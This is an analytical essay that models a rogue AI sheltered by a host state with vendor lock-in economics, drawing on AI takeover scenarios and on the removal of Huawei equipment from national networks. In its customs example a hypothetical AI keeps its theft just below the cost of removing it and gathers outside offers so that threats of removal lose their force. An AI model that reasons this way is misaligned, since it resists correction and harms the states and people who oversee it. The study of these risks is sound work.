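# Vendor lock-in in critical infrastructure as a model of how a sheltered AI becomes indispensable

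## What does it mean for a state to shelter an AI, and why would removing it have a price?

Vendor lock-in occurs when a customer would rather leave a supplier but stays because leaving is too expensive or disruptive. Economists call this burden a switching cost. Besides buying the new product, the customer must retrain staff and move records to a new system, and work may slow down or stop during the change. Businesses face lock-in with accounting software and cloud storage, and governments face it too, sometimes with a supplier they have come to see as a danger.

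A sheltered AI is an AI system that acts outside its developers' control and that a state, its host, knowingly protects for the state's own advantage. The host might want it for planning military operations, breaking into foreign networks, or running factories and ministries more cheaply than its rivals can. Nobody knows of a real case, but the removal of real vendors might help show what removing this hypothetical supplier would involve.

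### The bargain

An AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that does nothing without chips to run it. A model that has escaped its developers therefore still needs chips, electricity and somewhere to run undisturbed. It could lose any of these on the open internet, where cloud companies can close accounts and the developers can search for it. A state can supply all three, and it has borders that foreign police cannot cross. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 processors, while the finished model runs on a cluster of only a few. A country with almost no AI industry could therefore run a copy, though running thousands of copies across a government would take far more hardware.

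The host state offers computing power and protection, and the AI does useful work in return. The host can still expel the AI by cutting it off from the ministries, networks and weapons programmes where it works. The removal threat is the host's threat to do this if the AI misbehaves. A host would have unusual reason to rely on that threat, because the AI is only there because its developers' safeguards failed, and no court will enforce a contract with it.

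Few authors have written about such an arrangement, and mostly in passing. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) includes an early version of the bargain in its list of ways a rogue AI might gain power, suggesting that it could strengthen its allies "in return for protection and resources". *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario of the race to build superhuman AI, has a small group of American officials draw up a plan for an AI going rogue. They worry most that it might escape and ally with a foreign adversary. A note compares this to Cortés, who escaped from Tenochtitlán, allied with Tlaxcala and other rival cities, and returned to destroy Tenochtitlán with largely native armies. The state sheltering the AI would be in Tlaxcala's position, but the scenario does not follow the story from that state's side.

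The *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, another writer's alternative branch of the story, comes a little closer. In it, many countries have made it a crime to pay or assist rogue AIs by early 2027, but "some nations simply embrace the enhanced labor force". A companion post, *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, compares four further stories of escaped AI. In one the AI gives itself to spies, and in another it contacts the US president with demands. As the post summarises them, none follows what happens to a government after it takes in an AI. None of this writing quantifies what the host would lose by ending the arrangement.

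### Being able to remove it and being willing to pay

Suppose a navy has handed its logistics to a sheltered AI. An officer with the right key could cut the connection in an afternoon, but the next morning nobody would know which ships had fuel. The old planning software no longer matches the fleet, and the people who used to do the job have retired. Although the navy can remove the AI, a threat to do so is credible only if its commanders would give the order knowing these consequences.

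*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how safeguards might fail, draws this distinction when it notes that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down yet have no acceptable way to continue essential services afterwards. It lists several factors that shape any intervention, including the means to interrupt the relevant components, the dependence of important functions on the system, and the fallback capacity that exists independently of it. The first concerns the host's ability to remove the system, while the other two determine how much the host would lose by doing so. The paper states that its expression of these factors is neither a calibrated index nor a formula, so a host can use it to decide what to examine but not to calculate the loss.

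Barnett makes a similar distinction for governments that may one day want to halt the development of more dangerous AI. Most of the obstacles he lists are technical, such as chips that nobody can trace. Others would make restraint politically difficult even where it remained feasible. He includes dependence among these because the most visible downsides of restraint grow as AI spreads through the economy, the military and daily life. He rates this dependence as difficult to reverse, though less so than the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he rates as "almost impossible" to reverse. He also finds no clear points of no return for any of the pathways, which makes it hard to know when to act.

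Barnett would ideally let existing AI systems keep running while development stops, because that would make the halt less disruptive, both materially and politically. A host expelling its AI cannot limit the disruption this way, because it has to remove the system its institutions already use.

The host's ability to remove an AI also matters. Barnett calls verifiably deleting a model's weights an unsolved problem, since training alone leaves many copies on many chips. A capable system might also resist. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the company shuts down its misaligned model, but AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, later wrote in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that such a model might plausibly not "go down without a fight". Still, a host can remove an AI from its ministries without destroying every copy in the world, and it may be unwilling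 to do so even if the off switch always works. Most of what follows makes the generous assumption that the switch does work, because the available evidence is about willingness.

The removal cost is everything the host loses by expelling a supplier or an AI. The obvious part is the cost of a replacement, but the host also bears the interruption during the change, the lasting loss if the substitute is worse, and any retaliation. For a navy, the replacement might be the smallest of these. If the total exceeds the harm that the threat of removal is meant to deter, the threat isn't credible, and an AI that runs much of the government may be well placed to work this out.

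### The history of an idea

The idea that people might become too dependent on machines to switch them off is older than modern AI. Its best-known statement is in the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy (2000), then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought it to a much wider audience by quoting the passage in *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay in the magazine Wired.

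In Kaczynski's argument, people let machines make more of their decisions because the machines' decisions give better results. Society grows more complex, until the decisions needed to keep it going are beyond human intelligence. The machines are then in effective control, and people cannot turn them off because they depend on them so heavily that doing so "would amount to suicide". Each step is a sensible choice, and the machines gain control without conquering or deceiving anyone. Kaczynski wrote only that such a stage *may* arrive, and he also considered a future in which humans keep control of the machines.

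It was not Joy's main point either. His chief concern was technology that copies itself destructively, according to The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000), which criticized sensationalists for seizing on the extract.

The only price the passage gives for switching off the machines is infinite. It leaves out the price at an intermediate stage, when society relies on the machines but could still function without them. It also treats "the machines" as a single block, although a host government would face the choice of dropping one system and keeping the rest.

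*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states have served human interests tolerably well in large part because they could not run without human labour and thought. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them more or less content. The paper cites states that live on oil revenue, which need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less. If AI does the work, in effect pays the taxes, and staffs the police, this restraint weakens everywhere at once. States would adopt AI anyway, because their rivals are adopting it, it is cheaper than officials, and it promises more control. The loss of human influence could then become effectively irreversible, without any AI plotting to bring it about.

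This explains well why a host would give its AI a larger role each year, but not how hard the AI would be to remove. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators such as AI's share of national output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Those would measure how much work AI does, not how hard it would be to take the work back. Lock-in also concerns dependence on a particular supplier rather than on AI in general. A tax office could run entirely on AI and still change models over a weekend, if several models did the job equally well and the office had kept its data in order. Similarly, a host that could buy an equivalent system elsewhere would have little to fear from expelling the one it shelters, however automated its government had become.

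*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique whose two main targets include the account by Kulveit and colleagues, objects that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress. A scenario in which progress never stops also never shows a government trying to remove the AI and discovering what it loses by doing so.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) models mathematically how human skill decays as people delegate to AI. In the model, learning depends on the skill that people still have, so a society that has let a capability fall close to zero recovers it at a negligible rate. Past a critical level of AI capability, the loss becomes irreversible. That threshold would quantify Kaczynski's stage, and it is what a host would most want to know. According to the paper, however, current evidence supports the rates of decay but does not yet support the thresholds.

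*AI 2027* comes closest to showing how a decision to keep or remove an AI might be made. In October 2027 of the scenario, researchers at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, present evidence that their best model, Agent-4, is working against them. A joint committee of company and government representatives has the power to stop using it. The evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the committee votes 6–4 to keep using the model. By December, its successor, Agent-5, is advising the most powerful people in Washington, who would find losing access to it as "disabling" as losing a laptop and a best friend together. Humans could probably still shut it down, but the narrator says in retrospect that this was probably the last month in which they had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The military begins using Agent-5 in 2028.

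The committee becomes unwilling to remove Agent-4 in October, well before it becomes unable to. Removal would have meant giving up a lead over a competitor, but no service would have collapsed. The vote was also invented for the story, and in the scenario's other ending, which starts from the same branching point, the company does shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4 is OpenBrain's own product, not a fugitive, and the scenario never states how much money or how many months removal would take. It illustrates the problem well, but it isn't evidence of how much a state would lose by removing an AI it shelters.

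### What vendor removals can add

Evidence of what removal costs has to come from suppliers that governments have actually thrown out. A state hosting an AI would face a similar pattern. A government lets a supplier into systems that matter, later decides that it is a security risk because of who could control it (a "high-risk vendor"), and orders it out. Budgets, deadlines, missed deadlines and requests for more money follow, and much of this ends up in public records. The largest body of such records concerns Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. The closest case in subject matter is the Pentagon's removal of Claude, an AI model made by the American company Anthropic.

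Vendor lock-in cases are useful because nobody doubts that engineers can remove the equipment, such as an antenna. The record therefore mostly shows what removal costs and how long governments and companies put off paying for it. With a real sheltered AI, an observer could not easily tell whether the host was unwilling to remove it or unable to.

In telephone networks, too, a supplier can be cheap to remove from one part of the network and expensive to remove from another. The core network consists of the central systems that route traffic and hold subscriber data. The radio access network, or RAN, consists of the masts, antennas and base stations that connect phones to the core. The core sits in a few buildings, while the RAN is spread over thousands of rooftops and hillsides that crews have to visit. The industry calls it "rip and replace" when a government demands the change before the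 equipment has worn out. The operator then has to pay for a second network while the first still works.

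## What makes a threat to remove a supplier believable?

The second network is only one part of the removal cost, C. Call the price of the replacement K, including installation and retraining, the lasting loss from a worse substitute W, and the damage from retaliation R. The interruption takes a little more working out. If the service is worth v a month and takes M months to restore, the host loses v × M when nothing works until the last day, and about half as much when the service recovers steadily. The total is:

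C = K + vM + W + R

with ½vM in place of vM when recovery is steady. Against this stands L, the harm the host will suffer if it tolerates the misconduct. A host that only counts costs will carry out its threat if L is greater than C. If L is smaller, the threat is hollow, and a supplier that knows both numbers can ignore it.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a country has handed its customs service to a sheltered AI. A substitute system would cost $400 million and would need a year of steady improvement before it did work worth $50 million a month. It would also catch less smuggling than the AI does, which would cost the treasury $5 million a month over the government's five-year planning period.

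| Part of the removal cost | Working | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement (K) | | $400 million |
| Interruption (½vM) | half of $50 million × 12 months | $300 million |
| Worse substitute (W) | $5 million × 60 months | $300 million |
| Retaliation (R) | left out for now | $0 |
| Removal cost (C) | | $1 billion |

Now suppose the AI starts letting untaxed cargo through for smugglers who rent it computers abroad. The treasury loses $10 million a month, or $600 million over five years. Removing the AI would stop the loss but cost $1 billion, so the government tolerates it. At $20 million a month, the loss would be $1.2 billion, and the threat to remove the AI would be believable. The threat becomes believable at about $17 million a month. An AI that keeps the loss just below that can continue for all five years and safely take almost C, the cost of removing it.

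L includes only future harm. If the AI stole $2 billion in one night and could not do it again, removing it would recover none of the money and would still cost the government $1 billion. The theft would matter to this calculation only as evidence of what the AI might do next.

The same arithmetic explains why a government may keep a supplier it knows is inferior, since switching can cost more than the improvement is worth. Williamson (2009) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, that any comparison between an existing arrangement and a better one has to include the cost of switching. If no feasible alternative leaves a net gain after that cost, he presumes the existing arrangement is efficient, though critics can rebut the presumption by showing that the obstacles to switching are unfair.

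### How a supplier's position improves after the sale

A supplier can exploit a high removal cost without breaking any rules, by charging more. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006), a survey of the economics of switching costs, gives a simple model. Two identical firms compete for one customer over two periods, and neither can commit in advance to its second-period price. Suppose each period's supply costs either firm $100 and switching firms costs the customer $40. In the second period, the outside firm can't charge less than $100 without losing money, so the incumbent can charge just under $140. Both firms foresee this, so they undercut each other in the first period until the price falls to $60.

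The overcharge in the second year equals the switching cost, just as the customs AI could take an amount equal to C. The customer in the model still pays only $200 over the two years, which is what the supply costs, because it was compensated in advance. Farrell and Klemperer warn that their simplest models are misleading here, and that customers often don't get back all of the later profit through early competition. A host might have even less protection. If only one escaped AI is available, it has no competitors. If there are several, the host might get a discount on planning in the first year, but that would be poor compensation for sabotage in the fifth.

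Farrell and Klemperer also distinguish one-time switching costs from recurring ones. A customer that has learned two products can go back to the first without learning it again, but it bears the cost of returning rented equipment every time it switches. A host ministry that has trained its staff on a second system has therefore lowered the cost of removing the first for as long as the staff remember the training.

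Some evidence suggests that governments behave as the theory predicts. Farrell and Klemperer cite a 1993 study by Greenstein of the American government's purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s. Agencies tended to buy again from the supplier they already had, even after Greenstein controlled for other reasons why an agency and a supplier might suit each other. Switching costs are harder to measure. Researchers usually infer them from what customers do, and one estimate put the cost of switching brands of breakfast cereal at $3.43, which was more than the price of any of the brands. That figure presumably includes a good deal of habit. A host's reluctance to remove an AI might likewise be greater than the identifiable financial costs would explain.

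Switching-cost models usually take the size of the cost as given. Williamson's work helps explain where it comes from. An asset is "specific" to a relationship if it loses part of its value when its owner moves it to another use or partner. Examples are a machine built to one buyer's design and a clerk's knowledge of how one supplier's system behaves. *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (Williamson, 1985) describes how such assets weaken competition after the first contract is awarded. Many qualified firms may bid for that contract, and the winner may be barely better than the losers. As the work goes on, the winner's staff learn the job, the two sides develop a shorthand, and the people who deal with each other come to trust each other. By the time the contract comes up for renewal, the losing bidders are no longer on equal terms. Williamson calls this change the "fundamental transformation".

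Nobody needs to plan the transformation, and much of it consists of people getting better at their jobs. But it creates the danger economists call hold-up, where one side waits until the other has committed itself and then demands better terms. Williamson assumes only that some people would do this some of the time, and that it's hard to tell in advance who they are. A host would know roughly this much about an AI that had escaped its developers.

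Companies often escape hold-up by buying the supplier. Williamson's Nobel lecture describes how Boeing outsourced the highly specialized fuselage of its 787 to Vought and later took the work over. A host would have trouble doing the same with an AI, because owning the computers that run the AI doesn't give the host control over what it does. The host could instead keep its systems as standard as possible, so that another model could use the same records and connections. Williamson notes that buyers can design a product to be less specialized in this way, at some loss of performance. A host that took in the AI to get ahead of its rivals would be reluctant to accept that loss.

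### Two predictions about who gains power

Between states, this kind of dependence can become political power, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any state can stop trade at its own border. If its partner would find that trade hard to replace, the partner has a reason to stay on good terms, and the state gains influence even if it never makes a threat. Hirschman called this the influence effect. According to the economic historian Eichengreen, the book attracted almost no notice when it appeared, but it now underlies the study of how states use trade for strategic ends.

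Harvard Gazette's *When global trade is about more than money* (2025) describes a working paper by the economists Liu and Yang, who estimate how much pressure a country can exert by threatening to disrupt trade. They find that China has outsized influence over its trading partners, while the United States has less than the size of its economy would suggest. Size is therefore a poor guide to influence, and a sheltered AI that accounts for a small part of a ministry's budget could still have a great deal of influence if nothing else could do its work.

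Raymond Vernon's *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971) introduced the "obsolescing bargain", in which power moves the other way, from the company to the host government. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) explains how this happens. A mining company starts with more bargaining power because it can choose among several countries and knows how to extract the ore, so the host government offers it generous terms. Once the company has built the mine, it can't take the mine away. Meanwhile, local people learn the business and local competitors appear. The government starts to feel that it's paying too much, an attitude Vernon summarized as "What have you done for me lately?" (quoted in *The realist adjusts the sails*, Eden's 2000 review of his books). It then raises taxes, adds conditions or takes the mine outright.

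If this applied to a sheltered AI, the host's position would get stronger every year. The obsolescing bargain seems to fit the wave of nationalizations in the early 1970s, when developing countries took over foreign mines and oilfields, but even then some companies protected themselves. Chile nationalized the copper operations of two American companies in 1971. Kennecott had built alliances inside Chile and abroad and got nearly full compensation, while Anaconda had no allies in the country and got nothing. Kennecott had raised C by making sure other people would cause trouble if the government seized its mine.

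Factories fit the pattern less well. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Power could shift to the host country where the technology was mature and the subsidiary was not closely tied into a global business. Where the technology kept changing and production spread across borders, the company lost relative power very slowly and might even gain it. Eden and colleagues describe a study by Bennett and Sharpe of foreign car makers in Mexico, which found the reverse of Vernon's sequence. The government was strongest at the start, when the companies wanted access to the market. The companies' position improved once they had built relationships with local suppliers and dealers and the government was waiting for the next transfer of technology.

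The difference seems to depend on what the host has left after the company goes. A government that seizes a copper mine has the ore, the shafts and the machinery, and it can hire engineers to run them. If it seizes a car plant, it gets this year's model but no design for the next one, and many local parts makers still need orders. Vernon's prediction should therefore hold when the investment goes on working without the investor, and Hirschman's when its value depends on something only the supplier can keep providing. The same supplier can fit both descriptions. A foreign company that builds a power station can't take it home, but the host may still need the company's spare parts. According to Eden, Vernon worried late in his career that foreign investors rushing into Asian public utilities were setting themselves up for another obsolescing bargain.

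### What a sheltered AI would have at stake

A sheltered AI would have put very little of its own into the host's territory. The host would normally own the data centre and its electricity supply, and could run other models on the same chips. The AI's weights are valuable, but copying them costs almost nothing. Unlike a mining company that loses its mine, an AI with copies elsewhere loses little when the host deletes one.

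The most specific asset would be knowledge of the host. After a few years the customs AI would know which importers cheat, which records are unreliable and which officials ignore its messages. This knowledge would be worth little in another country, so it is in a sense a sunk investment for the AI. But the host would also lose this knowledge if the AI left, and the loss might hurt it more. The host would also have made large investments by rearranging its records around the AI and letting experienced staff retire. The host would therefore do most of the committing, whereas in Vernon's story the visitor commits itself while the host waits. For this reason, Williamson and Hirschman seem to describe most of the arrangement better than Vernon does.

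The AI needs the host's protection, but the value of that protection depends on how many other states would offer it. If the AI's only copy runs on a closed network in the host's capital, a threat to remove it would be about as serious as a threat can be. If three other governments would gladly take it in, removal would only mean relocating. Eden and colleagues note that cities now compete for foreign factories with tax breaks and other inducements. A company loses much of its bargaining power once it has built a factory, but an AI that can copy itself easily could keep its choice of countries indefinitely.

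Vernon's host governments grew stronger partly because local firms learned from the foreign ones. An AI's host could still learn in a similar way, by keeping detailed records of the AI's work and using them to train a system that it controls better. If the substitute became good enough, W would shrink towards zero and most of the other costs would fall with it. Kobrin's results suggest that this would be slow while the technology keeps changing, since the host would be learning to reproduce an older version of the AI. But his results come from factories in the 1980s, and software may be easier to imitate.

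Whether a believable threat deters the AI also depends on how much the AI would lose if the host removed it. Suppose an AI with nowhere else to go expects to gain 20 units of whatever it values from misconduct, and to lose 100 if it is removed. It should hold back if it thinks the chance of removal is above 20 per cent, so even a threat the host probably wouldn't carry out can restrain it. An AI with other offers might lose only 25, in which case it should hold back only if it thinks removal is more than 80 per cent likely. The host would lose the same amount by removing either AI. If the AI's other offers are good enough, even a threat the host would almost certainly carry out may do little to deter it.

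### Where the simple test goes wrong

The test so far assumes that the host makes a single decision about the whole system on purely financial grounds. Real governments can do better or worse than that.

A host can lower C before any dispute begins. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, observes that credible threats appear mainly alongside irreversible, specialized investments. A standby system is one such investment. Suppose the customs service spends $300 million in advance on a substitute and keeps it in working order, so that restoring the service would take four months instead of twelve. When the host later decides whether to remove the AI, it has only $100 million left to spend on replacement and faces a $100 million interruption. Adding the $300 million for a worse substitute brings C to $500 million instead of $1 billion. The AI's thefts of $10 million a month come to $600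 million over the five years, which is more than C, so they are now worth stopping. The money spent in advance is still a cost to the host, but it no longer affects the decision.

A host can also threaten to remove the AI in stages. Say that taking the AI out of one port would cost $100 million, and that its misconduct there costs $3 million a month, or $180 million over five years. Removing it from that port is worthwhile even if removing it from the whole customs service isn't, so the smaller threat is more believable. Staff would also get some practice with the substitute at the first port, which should make removal from the next one cheaper. This is probably a host's best answer to a high C, because the host never has to give up everything at once.

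Removing the AI in stages has limits. Some costs are hard to split between stages, since the ports may share one database, and running two systems side by side is expensive. The AI could also move its misconduct to whichever part of the service would be most expensive to take away from it. And after a partial removal, it would still run the remaining ports, where it could retaliate.

Reputation can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would lose money. If removing the customs AI would also discourage $500 million of misconduct by other suppliers, the benefit of removal rises from $600 million to $1.1 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion cost. This effect depends on having other suppliers to deter, so it is much weaker for a government that has handed everything to a single AI than for one with dozens of contractors and several AI systems. Reputation can also discourage removal,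 because a host known for turning on its partners may struggle to attract new ones.

Anger has a similar effect. A humiliated president might expel the AI without considering the consequences, and an AI that knows this has reason to be careful even when it calculates that it's safe. But removal is slow. In the customs example, service is bad for a year, and the president has to stay angry while ships queue outside the ports and importers complain on television. Anger might be enough to start a removal, but finishing one probably requires a law, a budget and officials whose jobs depend on completing it.

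Finally, the people who decide on a removal may not bear its consequences. A ruler who doesn't depend on votes could order a removal that costs the country $1 billion and personally lose almost nothing, so his threat to do it is quite believable. The same ruler might refuse a removal that would cost the country very little if the AI also runs the surveillance that keeps him in power. The harm from misconduct can also fall on other people. If the AI hacks hospitals in a neighbouring country, the host may count L as close to zero, and its threat to remove the AI for this would not be believable even if the replacement were free.

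## What has it taken to remove Huawei from national networks?

The customs service was a made-up example, but since 2020 governments have been learning what it costs to remove a real supplier. The United States, the United Kingdom and Germany all judged Huawei to be a high-risk vendor because the Chinese government might be able to make it spy on a network or shut the network down. The three countries started with different amounts of Huawei equipment and took different approaches to removing it. The American records are by far the most detailed because companies there must file invoices to be reimbursed.

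### An American bill that kept growing

The United States had less Huawei equipment than many of its allies. The four nationwide carriers had avoided Huawei and ZTE, a smaller Chinese manufacturer, according to the 2019 *Statement of Commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel* of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecommunications regulator. The buyers were small rural carriers, which struggled to make money in thinly populated areas and could get Chinese equipment for less. Some of their towers stood next to nuclear missile silos in Montana, and FCC subsidies had helped pay for such equipment. *With U.S. Restrictions on Huawei and ZTE, Where Will Rural America Turn?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in 2018 about a quarter of the networks in one association of 55 small carriers used some equipment from the two companies.

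In March 2020 Congress passed a law requiring the FCC to list dangerous equipment and reimburse small carriers for replacing it. In September the FCC estimated from a voluntary survey of carriers that replacing everything would cost $1.837 billion, according to Nextgov's *FCC Estimates Replacing Chinese Telecom Equipment Will Cost at Least $1.6 Billion* (2020). The FCC warned that the total might rise. Congress provided $1.9 billion that December, enough to cover the estimate.

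Carriers had asked for $5.6 billion by the time applications closed in early 2022. The FCC accepted $4.98 billion of costs as reasonable, which left it $3.08 billion short. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2025), the FCC approved 126 applications from 85 organisations in July 2022 and offered each of them 39.5 per cent of its approved costs. A carrier then had a year to file its first claim, and another year from the first payment to remove, replace and dispose of the equipment.

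Carriers could not easily replace two-fifths of a network and wait for more money to replace the rest, because all the major parts of a radio access network had to come from the same vendor, as Rosenworcel had explained in 2019. According to the FCC (2024), nearly 40 per cent of participants said they couldn't finish the work without more government funding. Several warned that they might have to shut down their networks or leave the programme, and in some areas theirs was the only mobile service. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *FCC Report Shows Urgency to Pass Spectrum and National Security Act*, the share of participants on schedule fell from 93 to 69 per cent between two of the FCC's reports, and more than 6,000 sites had insecure equipment. By November 2024 carriers had completed only 30 projects, and the FCC had granted 118 extensions that it attributed to the funding shortage.

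Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion in December 2024, more than two years after the FCC had reported the shortfall. In April 2025, the FCC raised the small carriers' funding to 100 per cent of their approved costs. It started a new one-year period on 8 May, which moved the deadline for most of the work to May 2026, almost four years after the FCC had approved the applications.

Taxpayers are bearing most of the cost. *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that a June 2026 auction of radio frequencies drew $3.572 billion in winning bids, and that the FCC used the proceeds to repay the loan. The bidders got frequencies for their money, but auction proceeds usually go to the Treasury, so the public paid by giving up that income.

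### How much have the Americans removed?

By 15 June 2026, more than six years after Congress passed the law, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of the 126 applications (42 per cent), according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026).

This figure probably makes the removal look less advanced than it is. A carrier can certify completion only after it has removed, replaced and disposed of all the listed equipment. Southern Ohio Communication Services had removed and replaced every piece by the spring of 2026, but it still needed more time because a disposal company hadn't told it what transport would cost. The FCC's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026), an order issued that May, gave more time to 27 recipients, including Southern Ohio. At least five of the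 27 had already taken out all their Chinese equipment. Another, Pine Belt Cellular, had switched off all its Chinese equipment but couldn't take some of it down because a migratory bird had nested on the tower, and the tower's owner couldn't remove the nest until September.

The applications also vary widely in size. The 27 recipients together held 65 of the 126 applications, and one company, Viaero Wireless, held 22. If Viaero completed all of its applications, the completion rate would rise by 17 percentage points.

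The spending figures are harder to interpret. By the end of May 2026 the FCC had approved claims worth about $1.49 billion, which is 30 per cent of the approved costs and less than the $1.9 billion Congress provided at the start. But until 2025 a carrier could count on being reimbursed for only 39.5 per cent of its costs, and a small company can't safely order a whole network on that basis. One provider reported that the partial funding had delayed its planning, permits and contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service. Claims also lag behind the work, because carriers have to support them with invoices. The low total therefore doesn't prove that the carriers could have done without the extra $3.08 billion. The final bill could still be below $4.98 billion, although carriers complain that prices have risen since they made their estimates.

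A government that announces a removal but funds only two-fifths of it may therefore delay the work by years without saving much money. This gives a host another reason to set aside money for removal before any dispute begins.

### What held up the work once the money arrived

The FCC's June 2026 report lists four main causes of delay. About 35 per cent of recipients reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17 per cent in December. Reports of worker shortages rose from 9 to 15 per cent and reports of bad weather from 4 to 15 per cent, while 11 per cent of recipients reported slow permits. Conditions may have worsened, but the increases may also reflect a change in which carriers are reporting. The June figures come only from the 80 status updates filed in the latest round, and carriers stop filing once they have finished, so difficult cases probably make up a growing share of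 those that remain.

Some of the obstacles described in the petitions behind the May order were small. Advantage Cellular had removed all its Chinese equipment and needed only three more pieces of the new network, which it could install in a few days. Its supplier moved the delivery date from February to March, then April, then 18 May, ten days after the deadline. Northern Michigan University was waiting for steel for three towers. Pine Telephone began installing a central router in January and discovered that its supplier had specified one that didn't work with its network. The right one wouldn't arrive until the end of May, and adjusting the network afterwards would take ten more weeks.

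A delay in one part of the work can hold up many others. Viaero's crews can't start work at a site until every piece of equipment is there, so a missing antenna leaves them with nothing to do. Crews were already scarce, because larger carriers wanted them too. Viaero also had trouble getting power distribution units, partly because companies were building so many data centres for AI. Point Broadband couldn't replace the Huawei routers at its own sites until it had replaced the boxes in 1,500 customers' homes, and each customer had to let someone in. Hotwire Communications had the same problem in apartment buildings with tens of thousands of homes. It emailed, texted, phoned and knocked on doors, but some residents still didn't respond.

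Some of the longest waits were due to location. Union Telephone had 115 sites on government or tribal land, where a permit typically took 15 months and in some places had taken 30 or 51. Some federal permits then allowed work for three months a year or less. In Alaska, TelAlaska had to send equipment by barge, and barges generally run only from May to September. Copper Valley Wireless also used barges, and then helicopters that couldn't fly safely in bad weather.

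None of the engineering is especially difficult, but the work involves thousands of antennas, and a different supplier, landlord or official can delay each one. The core has far fewer sites, though work there can also be delayed. By September 2026 Copper Valley had removed all its Chinese equipment and finished its towers, but it was still waiting to bring two gateways in its new core into service, which required two other organisations to help connect and test them.

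Customers have mostly kept their service during the removals, because a carrier can usually leave the old network running while it builds the new one. In terms of the removal-cost formula, replacement takes a long time but causes little interruption. The delay adds exposure, since the distrusted equipment stays in use until the new network is ready. A host that wanted to avoid any interruption would likewise have to leave the AI in its ministries for months or years after deciding to remove it.

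Gogo Business Aviation, which provides internet access to private aircraft, couldn't run its old and new networks at the same time. It had to test the new software on the ground and in flight, get approval from the aviation authorities, update its customers' aircraft, and then switch the whole country over at once. Its supplier was many months late with the software, so nearly everything else had to wait. A ministry with one central database might resemble Gogo more than it resembles a carrier replacing towers one at a time.

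### Deadlines that the regulator could not easily enforce

In May 2026 the FCC told the 27 recipients that it expected to grant no further extensions. In September it granted four of them another extension (FCC, *Streamlined Resolution of Requests*, 2026). NfinityLink Communications got until March 2027, after repeated late and faulty deliveries and a ransomware attack that delayed it by six weeks. Velocity Communications got until February 2027 because it needed mobile cell towers that were hard to find. Copper Valley and Velocity had each told the FCC in the spring that a single extension should be enough.

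The FCC refused two extension requests in March 2026 for lack of detail, but one of the applicants, WorldCell Solutions, reapplied in April with a fuller explanation and got its extension on 1 May. The law allows an individual extension only when the delay isn't the carrier's fault, and most of the carriers in the May order could cite a late supplier or a slow permit.

The formal penalties are severe. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the violation must repay all the money it has received, and the FCC can bar it from other subsidy programmes. But imposing these penalties on a small carrier could close the only mobile network in the area, which the programme was meant to avoid. The regulator therefore faces a version of the host's problem, because carrying out its threat would hurt the people it is trying to protect. Smaller penalties are easier to use. In May 2026 the FCC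 proposed to fine Stealth Communications $14,000 for refusing to let inspectors in, three weeks after extending the company's deadline by six months.

Most recipients of the May extensions had until 8 November 2026. The FCC's next report to Congress, due in December, should show how many met that deadline. Level 3 Communications, which didn't qualify for the first round of funding, has until May 2027. It is getting less than 30 per cent of its approved costs.

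### Britain's last one per cent

Huawei had been in British networks for much longer. BT, the former state telephone monopoly, chose the company as a supplier in 2005 when it was rebuilding its network, and Huawei equipment later ran in the core of BT's mobile network as well as on its masts. In January 2020 the government decided to exclude Huawei from the core but allow it a limited share of the rest. In July, after American sanctions threatened Huawei's supply of chips, the government banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected the new measures and their earlier restrictions to delay the spread of 5G by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

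BT estimated that removing Huawei would cost it about £500 million between 2020 and 2025. It was supposed to remove Huawei equipment from its core network by January 2023, but the government extended the deadline to 31 December that year. BT missed that deadline too, according to DCD, a trade news site. It had moved its 4G and 5G services off Huawei's core equipment, so more than 99 per cent of core traffic no longer passed through it, but the older 2G and 3G services still used it.

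The 99 per cent figure measures traffic, and old services carry very little of it. They can still matter a good deal to the people who use them, because old phones and some alarms and payment terminals can't connect to anything newer. An operator may also be reluctant to build a new core for a service it plans to close in a few years. Moving the first 99 per cent presumably brought most of the security benefit, but removing Huawei from the core altogether still had to wait for the last 1 per cent.

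The government had warned operators that they could be fined 10 per cent of revenue, or £100,000 a day, for missing a deadline. BT's revenue is about £20 billion a year, so a 10 per cent fine would be around £2 billion, four times what the company expected to spend on the whole removal. The daily fine would total £36.5 million over a year, which BT could treat as a running cost. When BT missed the deadline, Ofcom, the British regulator, still had to report on whether the operators had complied, so a fine was unlikely to come quickly.

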